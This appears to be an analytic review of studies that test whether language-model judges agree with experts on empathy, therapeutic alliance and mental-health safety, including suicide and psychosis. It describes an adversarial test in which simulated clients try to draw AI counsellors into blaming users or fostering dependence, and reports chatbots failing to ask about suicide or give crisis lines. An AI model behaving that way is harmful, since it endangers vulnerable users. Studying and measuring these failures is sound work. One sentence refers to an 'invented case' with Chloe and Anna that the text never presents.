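Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared three communication experts, crowdworkers and three language models on 200 text conversations. In each conversation, one person described a personal problem and another tried to help. The conversations came from four datasets, 50 from each, and every dataset had its own rating framework:

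- Empathetic Dialogues has three general questions, about empathy, relevance and fluency.
- EPITOME has one question for each of its three parts.
- Perceived Empathy has nine questions, mostly about how a response would make the other person feel, such as understood, accepted or cared for.
- Lend an Ear has six questions about what the helper did, such as giving unsolicited advice or dismissing the other person's emotions.

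Each expert gave 1,050 ratings. Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa that penalises disagreements by their squared distance. Kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.11 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The table shows ten of the 21 questions. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reference label for both the judge and the crowdworkers is the median of the three experts' ratings.

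| What the question asks about | Typical pair of experts | Judge and experts | Crowdworkers and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Exploring feelings | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Making the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Warmth and concern | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
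| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Paraphrasing to show understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Interpreting feelings | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Experts agreed most about acts that are visible in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. They agreed less when they had to infer what the helper meant or how the other person would take it. Kumar and colleagues argue that raters cannot observe intentions in a transcript, so questions about them encourage guessing.

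The low figure for interpretation, however, comes from one expert's disagreement with the other two. The second and third experts agreed with each other at 0.62, but the first agreed with them at only 0.26 and 0.29. The second and third therefore shared a fairly stable idea of what counts as an interpretation, and the first had a different one. If all three had been guessing, agreement would have been low for every pair. The first expert also differed from the other two on validating emotions.

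Training can also help raters judge inferred states more consistently. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (Chen, Swartz and colleagues, 2026) applied EPITOME's three parts to transcripts of real therapy sessions. The raters were university students who had studied some psychology and attended workshops with definitions, practice ratings and discussion. Three students rated each item for empathy and self-disclosure (how much personal information the client reveals), and six rated each item for rapport, which is the bond component of alliance. Chen and colleagues report ICCs for the students' average rating, from which the Spearman-Brown formula gives the ICC for one student.

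| | Average of the students | One student | Model and students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 0.826 | 0.61 | 0.732 |
| Interpretation | 0.763 | 0.52 | 0.749 |
| Self-disclosure | 0.749 | 0.50 | 0.781 |
| Reflection (restating or building on what the client said) | 0.654 | 0.39 | 0.658 |
| Emotional reaction | 0.634 | 0.37 | 0.601 |
| Rapport | 0.720 | 0.30 | 0.806 |

Agreement was again highest on exploration, but interpretation was second and warmth was near the bottom, the reverse of their order among Kumar and colleagues' experts. The difference could have several causes, since the two studies used different texts and the therapy study's result for each part of empathy is based on only 50 utterances. Still, it suggests that low agreement on interpretation is not inherent to the concept.

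The rapport ratings look reliable in the table only because six students made them. A single student's ratings have a reliability of about 0.30, not much higher than the 0.20 for a single psychiatrist's empathy scores.

High agreement can also make raters seem to have distinguished more qualities than they did. In Perceived Empathy, eight of the nine questions overlapped so much that an expert's answer to one was largely predictable from their answers to the others. Experts who agree on "seen", "validated" and "accepted" may be agreeing three times about one general impression. The three experts also shared a background, since all of them co-authored the study and one had trained with another.

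### Where the judge matched the experts

The judge's kappa with the experts' median rating ranged from 0.17 to 0.86, with a median of 0.60. It tended to be higher on questions where experts agreed more with each other. Across the 21 questions, the correlation between expert-expert kappa and expert-judge kappa was 0.67, while the corresponding correlation for crowdworkers was 0.17.

Part of the 0.67 arises because noisier expert ratings lower the maximum score a judge can reach. A low kappa between judge and experts is therefore hard to interpret without the kappa among the experts. Kumar and colleagues' main recommendation is to interpret the two together, and they suggest revising questions on which experts disagree before blaming the judge.

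The judge agreed least with experts on whether a helper had dismissed the other person's emotions. Its agreement with them was only 0.17, although the experts agreed moderately with each other (0.49). Of the 21 questions, this one is probably the most closely related to harm, so a judge with a respectable median score could still be poor at finding the replies most likely to hurt someone.

Crowdworkers had the same weakness. In one conversation, the helper answered a complaint with "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. One crowdworker agreed, but others labelled the remark as validating, as encouraging the person to say more, and as showing understanding. In 48 percent of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding.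 No two experts disagreed in that way. Crowdworkers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

*Nature Machine Intelligence* published a journal version on 11 February 2026. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) describes the models as almost as good as experts and much better than non-experts. This fairly describes the overall result but hides the failure on dismissed emotions. The judge also had some help from its prompt, which contained three example conversations with expert scores for each dataset, so it could pick up some of the experts' conventions.

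Kumar and colleagues also show that the F1 score is a poor measure for such scales. The experts' average F1 was higher on EPITOME's three-point scale (63.9) than on Perceived Empathy's seven-point scale (32.0), but their average kappa was lower (0.46, against 0.60). F1 treats a 5 and a 6 as a complete mismatch, just like a 1 and a 7, so a longer scale produces more apparent errors.

### Why a judge can appear to beat a pair of experts

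On 10 of the 21 questions, the judge's kappa was higher than that of a typical pair of experts, and for interpretation it was twice as high. This does not show that the judge was better at recognising interpretations, because the median of three ratings tends to follow the two experts who agree. The judge could score well by matching those two and ignoring the first expert, whereas disagreement with the first expert lowers the kappa of any pair that includes them.

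Averaging two experts gives the judge a similar advantage. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) divides emotional support into three behaviours. If a user writes that their sister ruined their wedding on purpose, the reply "That sounds so painful" soothes the user. "Could she have been overwhelmed herself?" reframes the event, and "She clearly wanted to hurt you" endorses the user's account of what happened and who is to blame.

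Two annotators from a university counselling programme and two automated judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the same 60 replies by GPT-5.6 to Reddit posts. Chi and colleagues compared each judge's ratings with the average of the two annotators' ratings, and warn that the resulting kappas do not show that the judges outperform people.

A fairer comparison would be between the judge and another expert, both tested against that average. A new expert should correlate with the average of *k* experts at √(*R* × *R*ₖ), where *R* is the reliability of one expert's ratings and *R*ₖ is the reliability of the average. This follows from the same reasoning as the ceilings for scores on a scale. The third column gives the expected correlation, using the weighted kappas as reliabilities, which is roughly right if the raters use the scale in similar ways.

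| | Two experts with each other | New expert with the average (calculated) | Qwen with the average | Claude with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Qwen's 0.71 on reframing is slightly above the experts' 0.69 but below the 0.75 expected of a new expert. On endorsing, both judges remain ahead after the adjustment. With 60 replies, though, the 95 percent interval for the experts' kappa runs from 0.04 to 0.64, so the lead could be due to chance. Chi and colleagues also used Qwen's scores to select many replies with high and low endorsement. This makes agreement easier, so kappas would probably be lower on ordinary replies.

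The same calculation suggests that the judge in Kumar and colleagues' study was close to expert level, but probably below it. The study's headline comparison is between the judge's median kappa of 0.60 and the experts' median of 0.58. If a typical pair of experts has a kappa of 0.58, though, a fourth expert tested against the average of the other three should reach about 0.68, or slightly less against their median.

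With the adjustment, a seventh student's rapport ratings would be expected to correlate at about 0.46 with the average of the other six. Chen and colleagues' model had a correlation of 0.676 with the students, so it predicted their shared impression better than another student probably would have. These correlations don't show whether that impression matched what the clients felt.

### Inflated empathy scores in MentalAlign-70k

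MentalAlign-70k, from *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026), is the largest of these comparisons. It uses 1,000 mental health conversations, each with one human response and nine from language models. Three experts with psychiatric training and four judges (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini) scored the responses from 1 to 5 on seven attributes, giving 70,000 ratings per judge.

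Consistency and absolute agreement in the table are both ICCs, but only absolute agreement is lowered by differences in strictness. The ranges cover the four judges, and inflation is the judge's average score minus the experts' average.

| Attribute | Consistency | Absolute agreement | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
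| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.74 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.18 to 0.81 | +0.03 to +0.40 |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

The judges were most generous on empathy, with averages from 4.57 to 4.78, compared with about 4.0 for the experts. A developer who accepted every reply that a judge scored 4 or higher on empathy would pass many that the experts considered mediocre. On understanding, consistency depended heavily on the judge. It was 0.87 for o4-mini and 0.36 for Gemini.

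Badawi and colleagues suggest that calibration can correct a judge with high consistency and a steady bias, for example by subtracting the inflation. That would work for ranking chatbots but much less well for scoring individual replies, because the ICCs do not describe individual replies. The researchers calculated them from nine averages, one for each model's scores over all 1,000 conversations.

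Averaging over so many conversations removes almost all random error. The nine averages for empathy have a variance of about 0.09. A judge that made a random error of 0.9 points on every reply would add less than 0.001 to the variance of an average, so its consistency would still be above 0.99. The judges' actual figures are lower, at 0.84 to 0.91, which suggests systematic differences, such as a preference for one model's style or a narrower use of the scale. The figures are also very uncertain because there are only nine averages. Claude's consistency of 0.906 on empathy has an interval from 0.43 to 0.96.

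The paper's error figures are more informative about single replies. GPT-4o's empathy ratings had a mean squared error of 1.391, and its constant inflation of 0.817 points accounts for 0.67 (0.817²) of that. The remaining 0.72 means that its typical error would still be about 0.85 points after perfect calibration. For the other three judges, it would be about 0.9. Some of that error comes from the experts' ratings. The reported reviewing time of 80 to 170 hours matches one reading of each conversation at 5 to 10 minutes, so the three experts probably divided the work. If so, each reply has only one expert's rating, and the dataset cannot show how well the experts agreed.

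The figures for safety and relevance are low partly because the experts' average ratings varied little between models. Their safety averages for the nine models all lay between 4.46 and 4.96, while those for guidance ranged from 3.07 to 4.51. Even a good judge would get low figures with so little variation, though the judges may also lack clinical expertise, as Badawi and colleagues suggest.

Training a judge on the experts' ratings removes most of the inflation. Rahman, Badawi and colleagues (2026), in *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support*, trained a small judge, TheraJudge, on ratings from the same project. On new conversations, its absolute agreement on empathy was 0.919, against at most 0.50 for the four general-purpose judges. This shows only that it learned how these raters score. Its typical error across all attributes was still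 0.82 points on a five-point scale, so, like the general-purpose judges, it is much better at ranking chatbots than at scoring individual replies.

The same paper reports 96 percent exact agreement among three clinicians on whether responses were adequate. The revised responses averaged 4.69 out of 5, so nearly all were adequate and chance agreement must have been high. The paper also reports majority agreement in 100 percent of cases, which is unavoidable when three people choose between two labels.

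### Whose rating is the reference

Most of Perceived Empathy's questions ask how a response would make the other person feel. In the original research, the people who had described their problems also rated how the responses made them feel, and Kumar and colleagues could compare their answers with the experts' on six questions. The experts agreed far better with each other (average kappa 0.60 on the same framework) than with the people whose feelings they were predicting (median kappa 0.11). Crowdworkers, who agreed poorly with the experts, did better at 0.33.

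Kumar and colleagues caution that crowdworkers and support-seekers may both tend to give high ratings, which would make their ratings similar even if the groups shared no insight. Weighted kappa also falls when one group is consistently stricter, so the experts could have ranked the responses correctly and still had a kappa of 0.11. A correlation would help to separate these explanations. Under either explanation, though, the experts' ratings would not be a good estimate of how strongly people felt understood.

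Researchers have long had to choose whose ratings of alliance to use: those of the client, who knows how the relationship feels; the therapist, who knows the therapy's aims; or an observer, who can apply one standard to many sessions. These ratings differ considerably. *Augmenting Interviewer Judgments of Patient Experience with Automatic Language Analysis* (2026) cites research in which therapists tended to underestimate the alliance their patients perceived. Chen and colleagues note that clients' and observers' ratings of alliance are not strongly related. Both predict whether treatment succeeds, but clients' ratings predict it better.

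That distinction may explain one of Chen and colleagues' results. They expected clients to disclose more after a session with high rapport, but found no association (standardised coefficient −0.003). Their model scored rapport from an observer's point of view, and they suggest that clients' own ratings might have given a different result. The students' agreement with each other and with the model could not have revealed any such difference, because the students and the model all rated the same transcripts from outside the relationship.

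Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, used the client's rating as the reference. After 793 text-based counselling sessions on a Chinese platform, 82 clients filled in the Working Alliance Inventory, and counsellors filled in their version for most sessions. The researchers trained a language model, also called CARE, to predict the clients' answers from the transcript, and tested it on clients whose sessions were not in the training data.

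| | Goals | Tasks | Bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with client: counsellor | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Correlation with client: GPT-4o, no training | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Correlation with client: CARE | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Mean squared error: counsellor | 1.36 | 1.61 | 1.24 |
| Mean squared error: CARE | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| Mean squared error: always giving the clients' average (calculated) | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.86 |

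Li and colleagues conclude that CARE gauges the client's view much better than counsellors do. The correlations support this, but the counsellors had a different task. On their version of the questionnaire, they rated the relationship as they saw it rather than predicting the client's answers. CARE also learned from hundreds of client ratings. Counsellors might do considerably better if they were asked to guess the client's scores and had feedback on earlier guesses.

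The error figures are less impressive than the correlations. The last row, calculated from the variance of the clients' ratings, shows the error from giving every session the average score. CARE's error is only slightly lower for goals and tasks, and about a fifth lower for bond. CARE is somewhat useful for ranking sessions from weaker to stronger alliance, but a single predicted score is weak evidence of how one client felt.

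CARE missed some cues in clients' behaviour. One client arrived late and left early but wrote politely, and the model inferred a high level of respect. Another praised earlier sessions, then gave minimal answers and stopped taking part in the activities, and the model gave too much weight to the praise. Human observers who focused on the wording could make the same mistakes and still agree with each other perfectly.

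Other influences on how people feel are not in the text. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues note in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* that people feel less heard and validated by a response attributed to AI than by a comparable one attributed to a human. A judge that sees only the words has to give both responses the same score, so it must be wrong about at least one.

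Each session has only one client, so researchers cannot estimate the reliability of client ratings by comparing clients. The ceiling for a model like CARE, which is scored against those ratings, is therefore unknown. The rating questions may also not fit a short conversation, and many chatbot conversations are shorter than a single intake interview. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), clinicians played patients in 120 single text-based intake interviews and then filled in the Working Alliance Inventory. In 50 cases they marked every item "not applicable", since one interview gives little opportunity to agree on long-term goals.

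Feeling supported is also a poor guide to some risks. Chi and colleagues had members of the public look for soothing, reframing and endorsing in the same kind of replies that the counselling annotators had labelled. A majority vote of about three people caught only 18 of 30 instances of endorsing that both annotators had marked. These were probably among the clearer instances, because the two annotators often disagreed. The single-rater ICC for endorsing was just 0.08.

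When Chi and colleagues told GPT-5.6 to act as a close friend, it endorsed more and reframed less than when it acted as a therapist. Members of the public rated the two versions almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. These raters read replies to other people's posts, and the study did not measure whether endorsing harmed anyone. Still, a user who is told that their sister clearly wanted to hurt them may feel understood. A judge of felt empathy should be checked against that user's rating, but a judge that detects endorsing needs labels from people trained to recognise it, even if the user would disagree with them.

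## Validation studies: automated judges of suicide, psychosis and other severe harm

Researchers who compare automated judges with human raters on conversations about suicide, psychosis and medical problems usually report that the judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. For severe harm, the number of dangerous replies the judge missed and the number of safe ones it flagged matter more. Papers don't always report both numbers, but readers can often work them out from the published figures.

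### Missed cases in conversations about suicide

The mental health company Spring Health developed VERA-MH, a safety test in which one language model plays a user who may be suicidal, a chatbot replies, and a judge rates the conversation. The judge checks whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about suicidal thoughts, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and stayed within the limits of an AI's role. It rates each of these five dimensions as best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm, or not relevant.

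*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* reports a validation of the test on 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three of six clinicians independently rated each conversation on five dimensions, giving 450 items. The three raters were unanimous on 336 items, split two to one on 113 and all differed on one.

Alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between GPT-4o, acting as the judge, and the clinicians' consensus. Three other judges scored between 0.77 and 0.82 against the consensus. A consensus is usually easier to match than one person's rating, so comparing the judge with individual clinicians is fairer. GPT-4o disagreed with individual clinicians in 232 of 1,350 pairs of ratings, about as often as the clinicians disagreed with each other (229 of 1,350).

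The consensus rating was "high potential for harm" for 106 items. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught the fewest of these, 82 (77 percent), and GPT-5.2 caught the most, 90 (85 percent), so each of the four judges missed between 16 and 24. Sonnet nevertheless had the highest alpha of the four, above GPT-5.2's 0.78. The differences are small enough to be chance, but they show that alpha is a poor guide to which judge misses fewer dangerous replies.

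GPT-4o gave the "high potential for harm" rating 98 times. Its recall was within the range of the other judges, so between 82 and 90 of those ratings were correct, a precision of 84 to 92 percent. That precision depends on how common highly harmful items were in the sample, where almost a quarter were rated that way. If only 1 percent of items were highly harmful and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to between about 14 and 27 percent.

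The full counts don't support the researchers' conclusion that the judge, GPT-4o, is usually more cautious when it disagrees with the clinicians. They relied on the most common mismatch, the 46 times GPT-4o chose high potential for harm and a clinician chose best practice. But GPT-4o chose best practice or suboptimal 61 times when a clinician chose high potential for harm, and did the reverse 53 times. Compared with the consensus, it was harsher on 25 items and more lenient on 25.

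Agreement also varied by chatbot. As a judge, GPT-4o had an alpha with the consensus of 0.92 for its own conversations and 0.71 for Gemini 3's. The other judges had a similar pattern, so any bias by GPT-4o towards its own responses is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The clinicians also agreed with each other most about GPT-4o's conversations. The overall alpha of 0.81 may therefore not apply to a newer chatbot.

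### Omissions and dangerous statements

Most of the harm in this validation came from something the chatbot failed to do.

| | Clinicians' high-harm ratings (of 270) | GPT-4o's high-harm ratings (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing signs of risk | 4 (1%) | 0 |
| Asking about suicidal thoughts | 145 (54%) | 45 (50%) |
| Guiding the user to human help | 134 (50%) | 50 (56%) |
| Being supportive | 2 (1%) | 0 |
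| Keeping within an AI's role | 37 (14%) | 3 (3%) |

The clinicians gave 322 high-harm ratings, 282 of them for omissions such as not asking about suicidal thoughts or not giving a crisis line. The reply in the invented case could also get a high-harm rating, because it never asks whether the worn-out user has thought about suicide. Under the VERA-MH instructions, Chloe is right in her dispute with Anna if raters see a possible risk in the user's message.

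Clinicians gave only 10 ratings for sharing information about possible suicide methods and 27 for diagnosing the user, while GPT-4o gave two and one. If the clinicians' 37 ratings on the last dimension mostly fell on the same conversations, about 12 conversations would have a high-harm consensus, and GPT-4o could have caught at most three of them. If they were scattered, there was little consensus to match. Either way, the recall of 77 to 85 percent mainly describes how well judges notice a missing question or crisis line, and is weak evidence that they would catch a reply that helps someone plan a suicide.

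The reference labels also come from only six clinicians, all of whom worked for Spring Health, and every author was an employee with equity in the company. The clinicians did not know which chatbot they were rating, but they trained together and received feedback after every 30 conversations. The researchers acknowledge that a shared workplace culture may have raised agreement, and they recommend a further test with outside clinicians.

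Even the consensus depended heavily on two psychologists. Each group of three raters included one of them, whose rating matched the consensus on 443 of the 450 items. A psychologist was the lone dissenter in only 7 of the 113 two-to-one splits, although about 38 would be expected if all three raters were equally likely to dissent. The psychologists may have applied the instructions more consistently than the counsellors and therapists did. But the majority vote hardly differed from one psychologist's rating, so a judge that matched the vote was largely matching the ratings of two employees.

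### One kappa for seven questions about psychosis

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) tested judges on replies to users with delusions or hallucinations. They turned 16 case descriptions from the clinical literature into first-person messages and collected replies from four chatbots. Two people answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of the 64 replies, such as whether it validated the delusion, embellished it or failed to suggest professional help.

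The two raters had a kappa of 0.80 and settled their disagreements by discussion. Psychologists and psychiatrists had helped write the questions, but neither rater had clinical training. Kappa against the agreed labels was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi.

Reese and colleagues chose kappa over F1 because they expected mostly "no" answers and considered kappa robust to class imbalance. Kappa is better than percent agreement here, but it is no more stable than F1 when harmful replies are rare. For the judge with 90 percent recall and 95 percent specificity in the earlier example, kappa falls from 0.85 at 50 percent prevalence to 0.25 at 1 percent, and F1 falls from 0.92 to 0.26. F1 is more misleading than kappa when harmful replies are common. If 90 percent of replies are harmful, a judge that labels every reply harmful has an F1 of 0.95 and a kappa of zero.

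Because kappa depends on prevalence, the results for individual questions are hard to compare. A jury that took the majority vote of the three judges had a kappa of 0.97 on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help but only 0.34 on whether it embellished the delusion. Reese and colleagues plausibly attribute the low figure to the abstractness of embellishment, but it could also arise if few replies embellished the delusion. Suppose a judge makes eight mistakes on 64 replies. If half the replies embellish the delusion and the mistakes are evenly divided, kappa is 0.75. If only six do, and the judge misses three and wrongly flags five others, kappa is 0.36. Readers need the number of "yes" answers to each question to tell whether the judges made more mistakes about embellishment.

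Combining questions with different usual answers can also raise the overall kappa. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for 90 percent of replies on three questions and "no" for 90 percent on the other four. A judge that gave each question its usual answer, without reading any replies, would have a kappa of zero on every question but about 0.80 on all 448 answers together. The judges in the study did better than this, with kappas of at least 0.34 on every question, but their overall kappas may still overstate how well they distinguished one reply from another. VERA-MH's overall alpha may be inflated in the same way, because high-harm ratings were common on two dimensions and almost absent on two others.

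The validity of one question is also in doubt. It counts challenging the user's delusion as unsafe, but Reese and colleagues elsewhere cite guidance for clinicians that encourages re-evaluating beliefs and offering alternative explanations. A gentle alternative explanation could therefore be unsafe under the question but good practice under the guidance, and a judge's kappa can't show which is right for a chatbot.

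### A judge validated on nine safe dialogues

A judge can achieve an F1 score of 92.6 percent while calling most safe dialogues harmful. In *MHSafeEval*, Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) had simulated clients try to draw AI counsellors into harmful behaviour, such as blaming the client or encouraging dependence. GPT-4o-mini rated the severity of each session from 1 to 5, and a rating of 2 or more counted as harmful. To validate this judge, two domain experts each labelled 100 dialogues as harmful or not.

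Against Annotator A, the judge had 86.8 percent agreement, 93.8 percent precision, 91.5 percent recall and a kappa of 0.327. Lee and colleagues describe this as strong alignment. These counts reproduce all four figures:

| | Judge: harmful | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A: harmful | 75 | 7 | 82 |
| Annotator A: safe | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 80 | 11 | 91 |

The judge labeled five of the nine safe dialogues harmful, so its specificity was 44 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 19 to 73 percent. A judge that labeled every dialogue harmful would have had 90.1 percent agreement with Annotator A and an F1 of 94.8 percent, both higher than the real judge's.

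Kappa is low partly because safe dialogues are so rare in this sample, so a kappa of 0.327 alone would not show that the judge is unreliable. The counts are more informative, and Annotator B's are similar. The published figures imply that B labelled 23 dialogues safe and that the judge called 14 of them harmful.

Lee and colleagues also left out dialogues that an annotator marked as neutral. This removed nine dialogues for Annotator A, who labelled the same number safe, and ten for Annotator B. The neutral dialogues were probably among the hardest to classify, so leaving them out may have made the judge look better than it would in use.

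False alarms matter a great deal for the study's main result, that attempts to draw the counsellor into harm succeeded in 91 to 99.7 percent of cases, depending on the model. The program revises its approach up to five times and stops once the judge reports harm, so each new attempt is another chance for a false alarm. If a counsellor never did anything harmful but the judge wrongly flagged each attempt with a probability of 5 in 9, the counsellor would be recorded as failing 98 percent of the time after five independent attempts. Even with a false-alarm rate of 27 percent, the lowest value in the interval, the figure would be 79 percent.

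These calculations don't show how often the counsellors were really harmful, because the judge's mistakes on successive attempts are probably related and nine dialogues are too few for a firm estimate. The calculations do show that a judge with poor specificity could produce a very high failure rate by itself. The judge's instructions may have added to the problem by naming the kind of harm the simulated client was trying to provoke.

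Some studies instead have too few harmful replies. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) reports that its main judge caught all six answers that most clinicians considered unsafe, but the 95 percent interval for its recall runs from 61 to 100 percent. Its specificity was only 55 percent, and about four in five of its flags were false alarms. In a separate sample of 120 answers, the judge flagged 44 percent as unsafe, compared with 6.7 percent by the clinicians' majority vote. A team might accept those false alarms if people reviewed every flag, but the judge's raw flag rate would greatly exaggerate how often the model was unsafe.

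### Graders of medical answers

GPT-4.1, OpenAI's grader for HealthBench, provides a baseline from 2025. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, it had a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians' labels, and physicians agreed with it 55 to 75 percent of the time, the same range as their agreement with one another. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for criteria that a reply met and criteria it did not meet. Physicians marked criteria as met 77 percent of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would have an ordinary F1 of 0.87 but a macro F1 of only 0.44.

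Even a perfect grader could not reach a macro F1 of 1 against individual physicians, because physicians often disagree with each other. It would score about 0.79 if their disagreement came from random slips, and at most about 0.76 if it came from cases that split them evenly. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, so it has some room to improve, but much less than the full gap to 1.

A newer grader did no better on the same labels. In *MeditronFO* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 31B had a macro F1 of 0.698, and physicians scored 0.672 when each was compared with the others. But two graders with similar scores against physicians can give a chatbot quite different marks. Gemma marked one model 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's grader had on the full test and 11.6 points higher on the test's hardest questions.

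The difference arose partly because Gemma was more lenient on criteria that the physicians' labels don't cover. Physicians labelled replies on 34 general criteria, but the full test has more than 48,000 criteria written for particular conversations. A grader's score on the general criteria does not show whether it applies the conversation-specific ones correctly.

Results can also differ on the general criteria. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a British re-implementation of the test, reports no statistically significant difference between three graders on the physicians' labels, so its developers kept the older GPT-4o-mini. With that grader, three chatbots had error rates of 19 to 22 percent on the general criteria, compared with the 8 to 12 percent OpenAI had reported. Other differences between the two versions could have contributed, and the re-implementation used only 250 conversations.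 *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) says its authors knew of no systematic study of how HealthBench results vary with the grader.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores. The study adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and compared nine grader configurations with physicians' labels. The graders' F1 scores, averaged over the two labels, were between 0.795 and 0.851, while two physicians scored only 0.756 against each other. The best grader was Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, and the worst was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

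The physicians' score of 0.756 is not a fair target for the graders, because the physicians were scored against each other and the graders were scored against reference labels. Two physicians labelled each item independently, and a group centred on physicians then settled their disagreements to produce those reference labels.

The two physicians agreed on 75.6 percent of items. If the group changed labels only where they disagreed, one physician matched the settled label on each of the remaining 24.4 percent. On average, a physician would then have matched the settled labels on 75.6 + 12.2 = 87.8 percent of items. Agreement and F1 were almost identical when the physicians were compared with each other, so a physician's F1 against the settled labels would probably also be close to 0.88, higher than that of any of the nine graders. But the physicians have an advantage because their labels helped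 to determine the reference. A fair test would need another physician who had no part in settling the labels.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses a fairer comparison. Three senior physicians graded answers to 159 items, and the researchers compared each physician with labels based on the other two, with a fourth physician settling disagreements. However, the rule for accepting the automated grader is lenient. The grader passes if its macro F1 is at least as high as the lower quartile of the three physicians' scores, or if its 95 percent confidence interval includes their average. A smaller sample widens the interval, which makes the second test easier for a mediocre grader to pass.

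### Why agreement between judges is weak evidence

Adding more judges is much cheaper than hiring more clinicians. Disagreement between judges can reveal errors, but their agreement is much less informative.

Lee and colleagues had a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reassess the AI counsellors' messages. It agreed with GPT-4o-mini on about 53 percent of nearly 3,000 messages, ranging from 41 to 62 percent across the eight counsellor models. The judges disagreed on the other 47 percent or so. If each yes-or-no question has one correct answer, one judge must be wrong in every disagreement, so at least one of the two was wrong on 23 percent or more of all the messages. Lee and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to real differences in the counsellors' behaviour, but such differences can't explain why two judges labelled the same message differently.

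The study of clinical answers shows how people can settle such disputes. Two clinicians were able to assess 46 answers that the main judge had called unsafe and a second judge had called safe, and they agreed with the second judge on all 46. The second judge's recall remained unknown, however, because in the main validation sample it had rated only one answer that clinicians considered unsafe.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges without any human labels. GPT-4o-mini answered 300 questions about regulated advice and automated decisions, such as credit scores and hiring, and 56 questions about violence and other overt harms. Each judge then answered six yes-or-no questions about every response.

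For overt harms, the judges agreed 92 percent of the time on whether the English responses were safe, with an alpha of 0.60. For regulated advice and decisions, they agreed 74 percent of the time, but alpha was −0.04. Alpha was also close to zero for translations into five other languages.

Much of the disagreement came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of these responses unsafe while the other judges called most of them safe. Haiku considered such advice inappropriate from a language model. If five judges always answer "safe" and a sixth always answers "unsafe", pairs of judges agree 67 percent of the time but alpha is about −0.2. The low alpha is therefore partly due to one judge applying a different standard, but this does not mean the other five were right.

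The responses included predictions with no warning that they might be wrong, such as a credit score range. In one case, Gemini rated the English response safe but its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking a warning, although neither version had one. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that this judge was better at recognising appropriate content than at detecting what was missing. If several judges share that weakness, they can all approve a reply that leaves out something essential.

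The judges in the suicide and psychosis studies also show signs of making the same mistakes. If two judges departed from the human labels independently, their agreement with each other would roughly equal the product of their agreements with the human labels. In both studies, every pair of judges agreed more than that. The table shows four pairs, with agreement measured by alpha in the suicide study and kappa in the psychosis study.

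| | Each judge with the human labels | Judges with each other, if errors were unrelated (calculated) | Judges with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide: Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o | 0.82 and 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Psychosis: Gemini and Qwen | 0.75 and 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Psychosis: Gemini and Kimi | 0.75 and 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Psychosis: Qwen and Kimi | 0.68 and 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

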